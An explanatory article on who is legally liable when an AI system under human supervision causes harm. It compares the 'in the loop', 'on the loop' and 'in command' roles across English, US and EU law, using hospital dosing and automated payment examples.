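# Legal responsibility for AI under different degrees of human supervision

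## The three supervisory roles and the ways the law assigns responsibility

Legal responsibility for supervised AI concerns who must compensate a person harmed by an AI system that a human was supposed to be supervising. English, American and EU law do not treat software as a person, so nobody can sue the system, and courts have to choose among the people and organisations around it. Legislators, armed forces and companies commonly describe the supervising person as "in the loop", "on the loop" or "in command", but nobody wrote these labels to determine who must pay compensation.

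Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to calculate doses of a blood thinner. The system misplaces a decimal point in a baby's weight and orders ten times the right dose. An infusion pump delivers it, and the baby bleeds internally and needs months of treatment. The hospital could have arranged its supervision in at least three ways:

- A pharmacist had to approve every order before the pump would start, and she approved this one. She was a human in the loop, a person whose approval or decision the system needs each time before its output takes effect.
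- The pump started on the system's order alone, while a pharmacist watched a screen showing thirty patients and could stop any pump. She was a human on the loop, who watches a system that acts by itself and can step in.
- Nobody watched individual orders. A clinical director had chosen the system, decided which wards would use it and set a maximum dose. She was a human in command, who decides whether, where and within what limits the hospital uses the system.

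The error, the injury and the cost of treatment are the same in all three cases, but the supervisor's position differs. The first pharmacist had the order in front of her, the second had to notice one line among thirty, and the director made her choices months before the baby arrived.

Four parties matter in a case like this. The baby is the injured person. The pharmacists and the director are overseers, individuals who hold one of the three roles. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. The company that built the system and put it on the market is the developer (the EU's AI Act says "provider"). A hospital that writes its own dosing software is both deployer and developer. If more than one party is liable for the same loss, a court can divide it among them.

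### Where the labels come from

The term "loop" comes from engineering, where a machine in a control loop measures a result, compares it with a target, adjusts and measures again, as a thermostat does. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, in which M. J. Pedelty divided control systems into closed loops with no human inside and systems with a human in the loop. Officials later used the phrase to explain policy. In 2020 the general in charge of North American air defence told a Senate committee that the military had to move from "human in the loop", or sometimes "the human is the loop", to "human on the loop", so that decisions could keep up with events. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) points out that in computer science a "human in the loop" can be an annotator who labels training examples for a learning system,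 a very different role from that of a manager who can override a hiring recommendation.

The three-part version comes from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission. In its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), under the heading *Human Agency and Oversight*, the group described three ways an organisation may achieve oversight. "In the loop" means that a human can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, which the group thought was in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". "On the loop" means that a human can intervene during the system's design cycle and monitor its operation. "In command" means that a human can oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its wider social and legal effects, and decide when and how to use it, or not to use it at all. The guidelines were voluntary. Human oversight later became a legal requirement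 for high-risk systems under Article 14 of the AI Act.

The Expert Group was advising on trustworthy technology and the generals were discussing speed, so neither was addressing compensation claims. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) also states that it does not aim to offer any legal interpretation. Even so, people can easily infer responsibility from the label. DiNapoli cites IBM guidance that human-in-the-loop approaches help ensure that "an actual person is accountable" for what an AI system does. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a US defence official says that a human is always in the loop and places responsibility for lawful use with the human operator and the chain of command. Having someone in the loop may well help investigators identify a person, but whether that person could have done anything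 about the harm is a separate fact that someone must prove.

### One label, several meanings

A court that wanted to rely on the labels would have to pick a definition. The standard definitions in the literature on weapons come from *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic that argues for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It defines a human-in-the-loop weapon as one that can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon can do both by itself, but an operator oversees it and can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon does both with no human input or interaction.

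The US military's own rules avoid this vocabulary. The glossary of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the directive on autonomy in weapon systems, defines a "semi-autonomous" system as one intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. An "autonomous" system can select and engage targets without further intervention once somebody has activated it. An "operator-supervised" autonomous system belongs to this autonomous class, with the addition that its design lets operators intervene and terminate engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". (In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from a Washington think tank.)

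Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) paired semi-autonomous with "in the loop" and human-supervised with "on the loop". The pairing is only approximate, because the department's current definition of semi-autonomous includes "fire and forget" missiles that lock on to a target only after launch, provided that the tactics for their use make it as likely as possible that they encounter only targets the operator chose. No one approves the target when such a missile selects it. The defence official quoted by NOTUS missed this difference and read the directive as keeping a human operator in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had pointed out before the 2023 revision that the directive contained no such requirement and that the phrase never appeared in the department's policy.

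The European definitions differ most from the military ones over "on the loop". Military writers use the term for a person who can override the system while it is running. The Expert Group's definition also covers intervention during the design cycle. It could therefore include both an engineer who adjusted the dosing software a year before the overdose and a pharmacist who could stop the system as it ran, while Human Rights Watch's definition would include only the pharmacist. A court would treat the two very differently, since the engineer may have been able to prevent the whole class of errors but had no chance of stopping this one.

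The meaning of "in the loop" also varies. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price define a human in the loop as an individual involved in "a single, particular decision made in conjunction with an algorithm". They say they made the definition narrow on purpose, because lawmakers tend to focus on that individual and ignore everyone else. It excludes the people who designed the system, bought it or set its limits. For a single decision, though, the definition is broad, covering anyone able to change or approve that decision, including people whom others would describe as "on the loop".

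The definition also does not require the person to be effective. Crootof and colleagues deliberately left this requirement out because the law so often gives people jobs they cannot do. Human Rights Watch, by contrast, classed a weapon as fully autonomous if a human was nominally on the loop but the supervision was too limited to count. A pharmacist who could not realistically follow thirty patients at once is therefore still in the loop under Crootof and colleagues' definition, but by Human Rights Watch's reasoning there is effectively no supervisor.

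Applied to the hospital, with the weapons definitions carried over by analogy, the four vocabularies give these results:

| Arrangement | EU Expert Group | Human Rights Watch | Department of Defense | Crootof and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist approves each dose | In the loop | In the loop | Semi-autonomous | In the loop |
| Pharmacist watches and can stop a pump | On the loop, or in it if she can intervene in every cycle | On the loop, or out of it if supervision is too thin | Operator-supervised autonomous | In the loop |
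| Director sets wards and dose limits | In command, or on the loop if this counts as design | Out of the loop | Autonomous | Outside the definition |

Readers are most likely to misread the bottom row. A system that a European policy document would describe as having a human in command has, in military vocabulary, no human in or on the loop.

Even if everyone agreed on one definition, they could still argue about where the loop begins and ends. DiNapoli gives the example of a driver who switches on adaptive cruise control and keeps steering. The driver is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if the process is keeping a set distance from the car ahead. A hospital's lawyers could make a similar argument by defining the process as "dosing" or "treatment". Crootof and colleagues think their own definition is misleading because focusing on one decision hides the people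 who chose the training data, framed the question and acted on the answer. They also list nine jobs that a human in the loop may be there to do, including correcting errors, protecting the dignity of the person affected, slowing the process down, and simply being a "warm body". A person whom a statute put in the loop to slow the process down may have had neither the information nor the training to catch a wrong dose.

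Baum and Laux offer the clearest fix, which is to define the roles by their causal effect instead of the spatial image. A human in the loop is a gate, meaning that the process produces no decision without their contribution. A human on the loop is a switch, able to prevent or change an output that would otherwise go ahead. This test distinguishes cases that look alike. The pharmacist is a gate if the pump can't start until she approves, even if she approves everything by habit. She is a switch if the pump starts automatically unless she objects within sixty seconds.

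They also keep part of what the Expert Group meant by design-stage intervention, which they call "anticipatory" oversight. This means setting boundaries for a particular place of use before the system acts, then revising them in light of how it behaves. The clinical director does this if she reviews the dose limit against the pump records. A choice that nobody can revisit later counts only as design. They insist, however, that the taxonomy is descriptive. It identifies who could in principle have altered the outcome, and they add that a person in that position also needs the capacity, information and authority to act.

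### How a court reaches a defendant

Judges apply older grounds for liability to AI because no legal doctrine is specific to whether a human is in, on or out of the loop. Several grounds may apply to the same case, and only some depend on what the overseer did.

A defendant is liable in negligence for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care towards someone to whom they owed a duty of care. *New statement on liability for AI harms*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, lists the English requirements as duty of care, breach of duty and resulting harm. American courts usually split the last of these into factual cause, legal or "proximate" cause, and damage. Judges measure breach against what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have done, so they compare a pharmacist with a reasonably competent pharmacist. The family must also show that proper care would have prevented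 the bleed. The duty is fairly easy to establish here because the harm was a physical injury. It would be harder to establish if the family had only lost money, because courts in both countries recognise a duty to avoid purely financial loss only in limited circumstances, such as when the defendant took on responsibility for giving advice.

An organisation can also be at fault itself through negligent supervision, which means carelessness in choosing, training, instructing or watching those who act for it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US case law, recognises liability for negligence in selecting, training, retaining, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent. Many American courts also require proof that the employer knew or should have known of the risk that the particular employee posed. English lawyers generally plead the same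 facts as ordinary negligence. The complaint against the hospital might be that it gave one pharmacist thirty screens.

An employer can be vicariously liable without being at fault. English courts consider first whether the defendant employed the wrongdoer or had a relationship with them akin to employment, and then whether the wrong was closely enough connected with what the wrongdoer was authorized to do. American courts consider whether an employee was acting within the scope of employment. Neither rule normally covers independent contractors. Someone must still have committed a wrong, so if the pharmacist took reasonable care, the hospital is not vicariously liable for negligence on her part.

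Agency law concerns a person, the legal agent, who acts for another, the principal. The agent's act can bind the principal if the agent had actual or apparent authority. The principal gives actual authority by words or conduct directed at the agent, and creates apparent authority by leading an outsider to believe reasonably that the agent had authority. Agency law is therefore most useful for contracts and statements, where the dispute is often about attribution, meaning whether to treat the words as the organisation's own. An "AI agent", software that pursues a task through many steps and acts on other systems by itself, is not a legal agent. The *Restatement*'s commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

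A party under a non-delegable duty may hand a task to someone else but remains responsible for whether it is done carefully. The leading English case is *Woodland v Swimming Teachers Association* (2013), where a schoolgirl suffered a brain injury during a swimming lesson run by a contractor. The Supreme Court held that the education authority owed her a duty it could not pass on. The court looked for a vulnerable claimant who was already in the defendant's care and had no control over how the defendant performed its obligations, and for a contractor who was negligent in the very function the defendant had delegated. Hospital patients easily meet most of these conditions. The last condition is hard to apply when the defendant delegates to a machine, because a machine cannot be negligent.

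Product liability shifts attention to the developer. In Europe the injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly includes software. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 applies to "goods", and it remains doubtful whether software supplied on its own qualifies. American law separates manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings. For the last two, courts use much of the same reasoning as in negligence cases, since they commonly look for a reasonable alternative design or a reasonable warning.

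### The UK Legal Statement

The fullest attempt to apply these doctrines to AI in England and Wales is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, published on 7 July 2026. It deals with harm that nobody caused deliberately. The Taskforce is a LawTech UK initiative supported by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls, who is the senior civil judge of England and Wales (Fountain Court, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). Six lawyers drafted the text in consultation with a wider expert group, and the public could comment on a draft until February 2026.

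The Statement covers negligence (including possible liability for *not* using AI), vicarious liability, non-delegable duties, causation, misstatement, deceit and defamation, according to 5RB's *‘Liability for AI Harms’ Legal Statement published*. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports the Statement's conclusion that existing law can largely cope without a special liability regime for AI. *AI and liability* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that the final version goes further than the draft on points including non-delegable duties.

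The Taskforce calls the Statement authoritative, but it is not legally binding (Stevens & Bolton, *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026), and judges are free to disagree with it. It may still carry considerable weight in practice. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* reports that courts have widely cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. In *AA v Persons Unknown* (2019), the High Court adopted the reasoning of the cryptoassets statement when it treated Bitcoin as property.

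## What it takes to be able to prevent harm

A negligence claim against an overseer depends partly on whether reasonable care on her part would have prevented the harm, and her role alone does not show whether it would have. The pharmacist watching thirty patients had a stop button for every pump but little chance of pressing the right one in time. Lawyers, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have all tried to list what an overseer needs to prevent harm. Their lists overlap enough to provide a test. An overseer has the power to prevent a particular harm if she has the information, judgement, authority and time to stop it.

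### Conditions for effective oversight

Some definitions of effective oversight are based on results. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) counts oversight as effective if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges it by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. These definitions suit a regulator comparing hospitals over a year, but they help a court less, because by the time a case reaches court the oversight has already failed once and the parties are arguing about whether it could have succeeded.

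Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, list conditions that an overseer has to meet beforehand. In their account she is effective if and only if she has all four:

- Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button. With software that assesses university applicants, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the output.
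- Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would help. The knowledge need not be perfect.
- Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion can remove it. So can a job, such as watching a fleet of driverless vehicles, that is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
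- Fitting intentions are a genuine wish to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees university admissions may have the other three and use them to do damage.

A broken stop button gives an overseer no causal power, and neither does a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. Sterz and colleagues call these pseudo-options. An unattractive option still counts as a real one. People seem to sense when they lack a real option. In the *Don't blame me* (2026) experiment, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash.

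According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions are together enough for moral responsibility, but an overseer also needs fitting intentions to be effective. A pharmacist who could have stopped the overdose and didn't bother was ineffective, but she had the power to stop it, so a test of that power should leave out her motives. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and accept that an overseer and a deployer can both be responsible for the same risk. They warn against treating their account as a blueprint for the law, since legal definitions of responsibility differ between fields and countries.

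Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta's article on Spanish and French law starts from civil liability instead. Its abstract, in Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026), gives four material conditions of control. The operator must be able to see the relevant information, understand how the system works, be genuinely free to contradict it and have the power to intervene effectively. The first two conditions divide Sterz and colleagues' epistemic access, which is useful because a clerk can have all the right data on her screen without knowing what the system did with it. Silva Urdaneta also adds the freedom to contradict the system. A junior employee may know that an output is wrong and have a "reject" button, yet work for a manager who treats every rejection as a mistake.

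Silva Urdaneta distinguishes whether the operator had the capacity to control the process from whether the operator used it, and sets no condition about intentions. For anyone to be liable, she also requires the claimant to prove causation, if appropriate through the doctrine of loss of chance, which compensates people for losing a chance of a better outcome. In her account, if the operator lacked control, liability does not pass automatically to the deployer or developer. A court must determine who controlled the technical, organisational and decision-making conditions that mattered.

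Neither list includes time as a separate condition. Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as damaging the other conditions. A few seconds' warning may be too short to understand a problem, and an override that is available for a split second may be impossible to press. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which covers AI models that write and test software, does list time separately and requires a decision window longer than a competent reviewer needs. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) draw on control engineering to describe control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and they include too little reaction time among the ways it can fail.

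### What the human's answer can change

A different approach sets aside the overseer's abilities and looks at what the system allows her answer to do. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) borrow the "oracle machine" from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what programs can compute. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source and continue with whatever answer it gets. Here the outside source is a human. The developer writes the program without knowing how the human will answer, and the answers don't have to be right or even consistent.

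The classification then goes in steps:

1. Draw every possible run of the program as a tree, with a fork wherever different answers would send it different ways.
2. Find the "real queries". A query is real if the program forks at that point and the branches do not all have the same set of possible outputs.
3. Leave out the emergency stop. The human may halt the program at any query, but a halt with no output does not make the query real.
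4. Count the real queries.

If the program consults the human but none of the queries is real, the setup is "trivial monitoring". The input alone determines the output, and the human can only block it. If the program makes exactly one real query and ends by outputting the human's answer, the setup is "endpoint action". If it makes several real queries, perhaps without limit, the setup is "involved interaction". Mathematicians would call endpoint action a many-one reduction and involved interaction a Turing reduction.

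Chiodo and colleagues illustrate this with a route planner. In trivial monitoring, the driver enters a start and a destination, and the planner offers one route, which she can accept or reject. In endpoint action, it offers several routes, perhaps labelled as the fastest, the most fuel-efficient and the most reliable, and she picks one. In involved interaction, she types that she wants to visit her sibling. The planner asks when she is travelling, then when she has to arrive, what she is bringing and who is coming too, and each answer affects what it asks next. It may suggest that she take the train or travel on a different day.

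As a result, different schemes can give the same person different labels. Suppose the hospital's pharmacist must approve each dose and can only answer yes or no. The EU Expert Group, Human Rights Watch and Crootof and colleagues would all put her in the loop. In Chiodo and colleagues' scheme, she performs trivial monitoring, which they associate with being *on* the loop. If she could type in a different dose, she would be performing endpoint action under their scheme.

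Even in the "trivial" category, the pharmacist can prevent a tenfold overdose by pressing "no", and Chiodo and colleagues accept that stopping a system can be a crucial safety role. The category is more useful for identifying which harms she can prevent, namely those the system would cause by acting. If the baby urgently needs some dose of the drug, a refusal leaves the baby untreated, and she can't supply the right dose herself.

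The scheme also does not account for how much a person can handle. A planner could ask the driver twenty yes-or-no questions, or present one list with every combination of answers. Chiodo and colleagues note that the two can be equivalent as computations, but the list would have 2^20 entries, more than a million. A lawyer also cannot identify a real query by looking at one screen, because whether an answer matters depends on the rest of the program. A query might look important but feed into a calculation that can reach the same set of results whatever the answer.

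### Tracing a failure through many exchanges

Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because it gives the human more influence and shows more of how the machine works. But they argue that it also makes responsibility harder to trace, and they call this trade-off between explainability and responsibility unavoidable. When a person only accepts or rejects an output, an investigator can find that one decision. In a long exchange, the person's answers change what the machine does next, and the machine's questions change how the person sees the task. Even with a log of every exchange, an investigator may not be able to tell which one caused the harm.

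Research on failures in AI agents partly tests that claim. Researchers look for the "mistake step", which *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the system to fail. Runs can have hundreds of steps, and *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes tracing them by hand as prohibitively expensive and prone to inconsistency. Automated tracing has also been poor. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, which contains expert-labelled failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best automated method identified the agent responsible 53.5% of the time and the mistake step only 14.2% of the time.

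So long interactions really are hard to trace, but "unavoidable" looks too strong. A later method from 2025, also cited in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reached 36.2% on the step by using causal inference. The developers of *AgenTracer* (2025) labelled more than 2,000 failed runs, partly through counterfactual replay, in which a researcher changes a step, runs the system again and sees whether it still fails. A court also needs less detail than an engineer. It usually has to know which party's error caused the loss, and identifying the agent is easier than identifying the step. (An average accuracy of 53.5% would not, of course, prove anything on the balance of probabilities in a particular case.)

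Replay is limited when one of the participants is human. An investigator can rerun the software with a different answer from the clerk, but can't use replay to learn how she would have answered a different question. Early mistakes may be especially hard to find. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports that failures in the middle and late stages of a run tend to leave clearer signals, such as conflicting evidence or an action that visibly failed.

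For cases where tracing fails, Chiodo and colleagues suggest borrowing from English asbestos litigation. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords held employers liable for materially increasing a worker's risk of mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, although nobody could prove whose asbestos had caused it. Each employer paid in proportion to the risk it had created, until Parliament let mesothelioma victims recover in full from any one of them. The analogy is loose, because medical science could not identify the source of the fatal fibres, whereas investigators with a good log and a replay may well identify the mistake. English courts have also kept the exception narrow.

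A more basic problem with preferring a simple setup because it is easy to trace is that the easiest event to find may have had little to do with the harm. An investigator can quickly find the human's approval, but everything the machine did before it remains a black box. Silva Urdaneta avoids this problem by treating traceability as a matter of evidence rather than a condition of control. If the hospital loses its logs, it becomes harder to prove that the pharmacist could have stopped the overdose, but the loss doesn't change whether the pharmacist had that power.

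### Four chances multiplied together

These accounts can be combined into a single estimate. To stop a harm, an overseer has to get through four stages, and failing at any one of them is enough to let the harm happen:

power to prevent harm = noticing × judging × authority × time

Noticing is the chance that the supervisor becomes aware of the problem. Judging is the chance that she then recognises it as wrong. Authority is the chance that she is allowed to stop it and has a working control. Time is the chance that her action takes effect before the harm occurs. Each chance assumes success at the earlier stages, so they can be multiplied even if the stages influence one another. The time she has to think belongs under judging, because counting it again under time would penalise her twice.

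No court uses this formula, but researchers who study review commonly multiply chances in this way. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated checks on American food-assistance payments. The simulation assumed that an AI tool had an 80% chance of flagging each error it could detect, and that a reviewer had an 80% chance of correcting each flagged error. If reviewers get through every flag, they correct 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of the detectable errors. Income that an applicant never disclosed leaves no trace in the file, so the tool has no chance of flagging those errors and the reviewer's skill makes no difference.

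The estimates should describe a reasonably careful person in the role, not the individual who was on duty. Otherwise a clerk who spent the afternoon watching football would score close to zero on noticing and could present her carelessness as a lack of power. The dull job that Sterz and colleagues describe is different. If any normal person's attention would drift, the job itself makes even a careful person unlikely to notice.

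Organisations can measure some of these chances. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends planting known faults to see how many a reviewer catches, timing drills in which someone has to halt the system, and comparing how often a reviewer overrides the machine with how often the machine is wrong. A reviewer who has never overridden a machine known to make errors is probably not reviewing its output. These results will vary because attention changes even within a session. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people resolved half of the hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one in eleven when a single correct task came in between.

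*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), an older alternative, uses information theory to measure the human's comparative causal responsibility in working with a machine. It assumes full knowledge of how both the human and the automation behave, and it ignores timing. A court would mainly want to know about timing if the person received an alarm after the damage was done.

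### A worked example with 4,000 payments

In a hypothetical company, an AI agent makes 4,000 payments in an eight-hour day, and 20 of them are wrong. The company could supervise the agent in one of three ways.

If a clerk had to approve all 4,000 payments made in an eight-hour day, she would have 7.2 seconds for each. She would see every payment and could reject any of them, and no money would move until she decided, so noticing, authority and time would all be 1. But 7.2 seconds is rarely enough to compare a payment with its invoice, and she would recognise only one error in five.

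Alternatively, the agent could pay without approval while a monitor responds to alerts. The alerts catch half of the errors. The monitor can investigate each alert properly and judges 80% of them correctly. He has full authority to cancel payments, but nine times out of ten the money has gone before he can act.

Or a finance director could set a limit in advance on the size of the agent's payments. She never reviews individual payments, but the software blocks 15 of the 20 errors because they are above the limit.

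| Arrangement | Noticing | Judging | Authority | Time | Share stopped | Errors stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk approves each payment | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Monitor responds to alerts | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.8 |
| Director sets a ceiling | – | – | – | – | 0.75 | 15 |

The director, who is furthest from any individual payment, prevents the most errors. The monitor is four times as good as the clerk at judging what he sees and prevents the fewest. None of this follows from being in command, in the loop or on the loop, because changing a single number can reverse the order:

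- Suppose the bank holds each payment for an hour, so that the monitor can act in time on nine alerts out of ten. His share rises to 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.36, or 7.2 errors, and he overtakes the clerk.
- Suppose twenty clerks share the approvals and have 144 seconds for each payment. If they then recognise 80% of the errors, they stop 16, one more than the ceiling does.
- Suppose most of the errors are small duplicate payments and only two exceed the ceiling. The director now stops two, half as many as the single clerk.
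- Suppose the clerk can only refer a doubtful payment to a manager who always releases it. Her authority falls to zero, and so does her power, however good her judgement.

The clerk's difficulty is largely the volume of payments. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, proposes that review can be substantive only if the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs is no more than the reviewers' available time. If a proper check takes two minutes, 4,000 payments need 8,000 minutes, and the clerk has 480. Nobody has calibrated this hypothesis, but Naito cites evidence from patent offices that fits it. When examiners won promotions that cut their hours per application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Naito is mainly concerned with institutions that can't control how much outsiders submit, whereas the company in the example chose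 both the number of payments and the number of clerks. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that organisations set limits in advance, instead of queuing decisions for approval, when there is too little time for a competent review.

The table counts errors, not money, and it leaves out the cost of delaying genuine payments above the ceiling. More importantly for a court, the clerk's 0.2 is an average over 20 different errors. In seven seconds, a clerk may easily spot an extra zero on a routine bill but be unable to spot a fraudulent change of bank details. An English court normally requires proof that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the loss. If a careful clerk would have had a 20% chance of catching the particular error, a claim against an inattentive clerk would ordinarily fail on causation. If the error was the extra zero, a careful clerk might have had a 95% chance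 of catching it, and the inattentive clerk could be liable.

### Who set the numbers

The figures in the table describe each overseer's power at the moment a payment goes out. Whoever set the overseers' working conditions held a different, earlier power. The clerk scores low on judging because someone assigned the clerk 4,000 approvals a day. The monitor scores low on time because someone chose alerts that arrive after payment, or chose not to hold payments back.

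Gaube and colleagues separate these levels. Real-time oversight applies to single outputs, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. Systemic oversight means reviewing many cases together and changing the system, the task or the organisation to prevent future harm. They mainly warn about structures that give people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm, and the clerk is a fairly clear example. Chin and colleagues similarly say that control exists at different levels and is always relative to a particular person or group. The finance director may have no control over the payment that leaves at 10.14 a.m. but a great deal over how many wrong payments leave in a month.

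Power over the design of a role has the same four requirements. The director has to know that the agent makes mistakes, judge which safeguard would work, have the authority to introduce it, and do so before the loss. Her seniority gives her only the authority. If the developer knew that alerts ran late and did not tell her, she may have had no reason to change anything. If the delay is built into the software and customers can't alter it, only the developer can remove it, although the company could still hold payments back or stop using the agent.

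This earlier power can also grow while the overseer's stays the same. On Monday morning, nobody at the company may know that the alerts come too late. By Friday, the finance department has five days of records showing that the overseer prevented about four errors out of a hundred. His chance of stopping the next one is still about 4%, but the director now knows this and has the weekend to act on it.

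## Liability of the person who approves each decision

Approving a decision that causes harm does not by itself establish negligence, because the person who approved it may have taken every reasonable care. She is still the easiest overseer to blame, since her name is on the record beside the harmful output. The usual argument against her is that she had the final say and could have prevented the harm by refusing, so her approval caused it.

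### The argument from the final say

Others may share legal responsibility with the person who approves a decision, even though she acted last. The hospital chose the dosing software before the pharmacist saw the order, and the developer had already written the faulty code. English and American courts accept that one injury can have several legal causes. Judges once gave special weight to the last chance to avoid an accident. In *Davies v Mann* (1842), a man left his donkey on a public highway with its forefeet tied, and the defendant's wagon ran it over. The owner recovered his loss despite his own carelessness because the driver could still have avoided the animal. Later judges developed this into a rule that the party with the last opportunity to avoid the accident bore the whole loss. The rule made some sense when courts had to award everything or nothing. Parliament let English courts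 divide losses between careless parties in 1945, and most American states now do the same. Judges have largely abandoned the rule, and blaming the approver alone because she acted last would revive it.

The pharmacist could have pressed "no", but she needed a reason to, because refusing every order would leave patients without blood thinners. A court would consider whether a reasonably competent pharmacist with the same screen and the same amount of time would have refused this order. The design of the screen could decide the case. If it lists a baby's weight as 40 kg, any competent pharmacist should stop. If it shows only a volume in millilitres beside a patient number, she may have to redo the calculation from the chart to find the misplaced decimal point.

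The pump could not start without her approval, so her approval was a cause of the bleed, just as it was a cause of every successful treatment that day. For negligence, the family also has to show that the bleed would not have happened if she had been careful.

An approver can't always escape liability by saying that she would have approved anyway. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), a doctor failed to attend a child with breathing difficulties and argued that she would not have put a tube into his airway even if she had come. The House of Lords held that a court must first decide what she would have done. If she would have done nothing, it must then decide whether doing nothing would have been negligent. The doctor won because responsible experts supported leaving the child without a tube. A pharmacist who skips a check therefore can't escape liability by proving that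 she would have ignored an obvious tenfold error.

Proving what a careful review would have achieved can be difficult with AI. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the Taskforce's Legal Statement for medical claims, points out that it may be impossible to reproduce what the system would have generated if used appropriately. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the Taskforce thinks that courts can draw inferences against a defendant who failed to keep records, and that experts can run simulations with different inputs or safeguards. Mishcon de Reya adds that where several careless parties contributed to a single harm, a court may accept proof that each made a material contribution, even if no single contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it. That would help the baby's family if the developer, the hospital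 and the pharmacist had all been careless, though the family would still have to prove the pharmacist's carelessness.

### When a doctor may rely on a wrong answer

English courts judge a professional's care against the practice of the profession. Under *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have supported what she did. The supporting opinion must also withstand logical analysis under *Bolitho*. American courts also start from professional practice, although states differ on whether following custom is enough to rule out negligence.

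Clyde & Co expects the *Bolam* test to remain central when clinicians use AI. The Taskforce describes reasonable care as "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific" and expects courts to rely on expert evidence and any regulatory guidance. According to A&O Shearman's summary of the Taskforce's general pointers, a professional is likely to breach her duty if she fails to investigate whether a system suits the task, particularly when the system is new or its supplier untested. She should also understand the system well enough to use it for other people, and is likely to be negligent if she fails to oversee its outputs.

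Much of this concerns work that must be done before any particular output arrives. A solicitor with her own practice chooses her software and can investigate it, but a radiologist employed by a hospital probably uses whatever the hospital bought, with whatever training it provided. If the radiologist had no say in the purchase and no way to learn the tool's weaknesses, a complaint about poor investigation should be directed at the hospital, even though her name is on the report.

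A person who relies on a wrong output has not necessarily been careless. Suppose the system marks a scan as clear, and the radiologist examines it as carefully as her colleagues would but also misses a small tumour. Clyde & Co expects her lawyers to argue that she breached no duty and that the claim against her fails. The patient might then turn to the developer, but British product liability law may not cover software sold on its own. Mondaq's *Doctors, bots and the buck* reports that Medical Protection, which defends and indemnifies doctors, calls this a gap. The hospital may still be liable on other grounds. The lack of another defendant would not be evidence that the radiologist was careless, though it might tempt a sympathetic judge to find fault with her.

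A doctor can also get into trouble by avoiding AI. The Taskforce thinks that a professional may sometimes be negligent for *not* using it, and Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* lists its three examples:

- A radiologist doesn't use an affordable system that is extremely effective at finding cancerous tumours.
- An auditor doesn't use AI to look for fraud among a very large number of similar transactions.
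- A solicitor doesn't advise a client to consider an AI tool for reviewing a large volume of documents.

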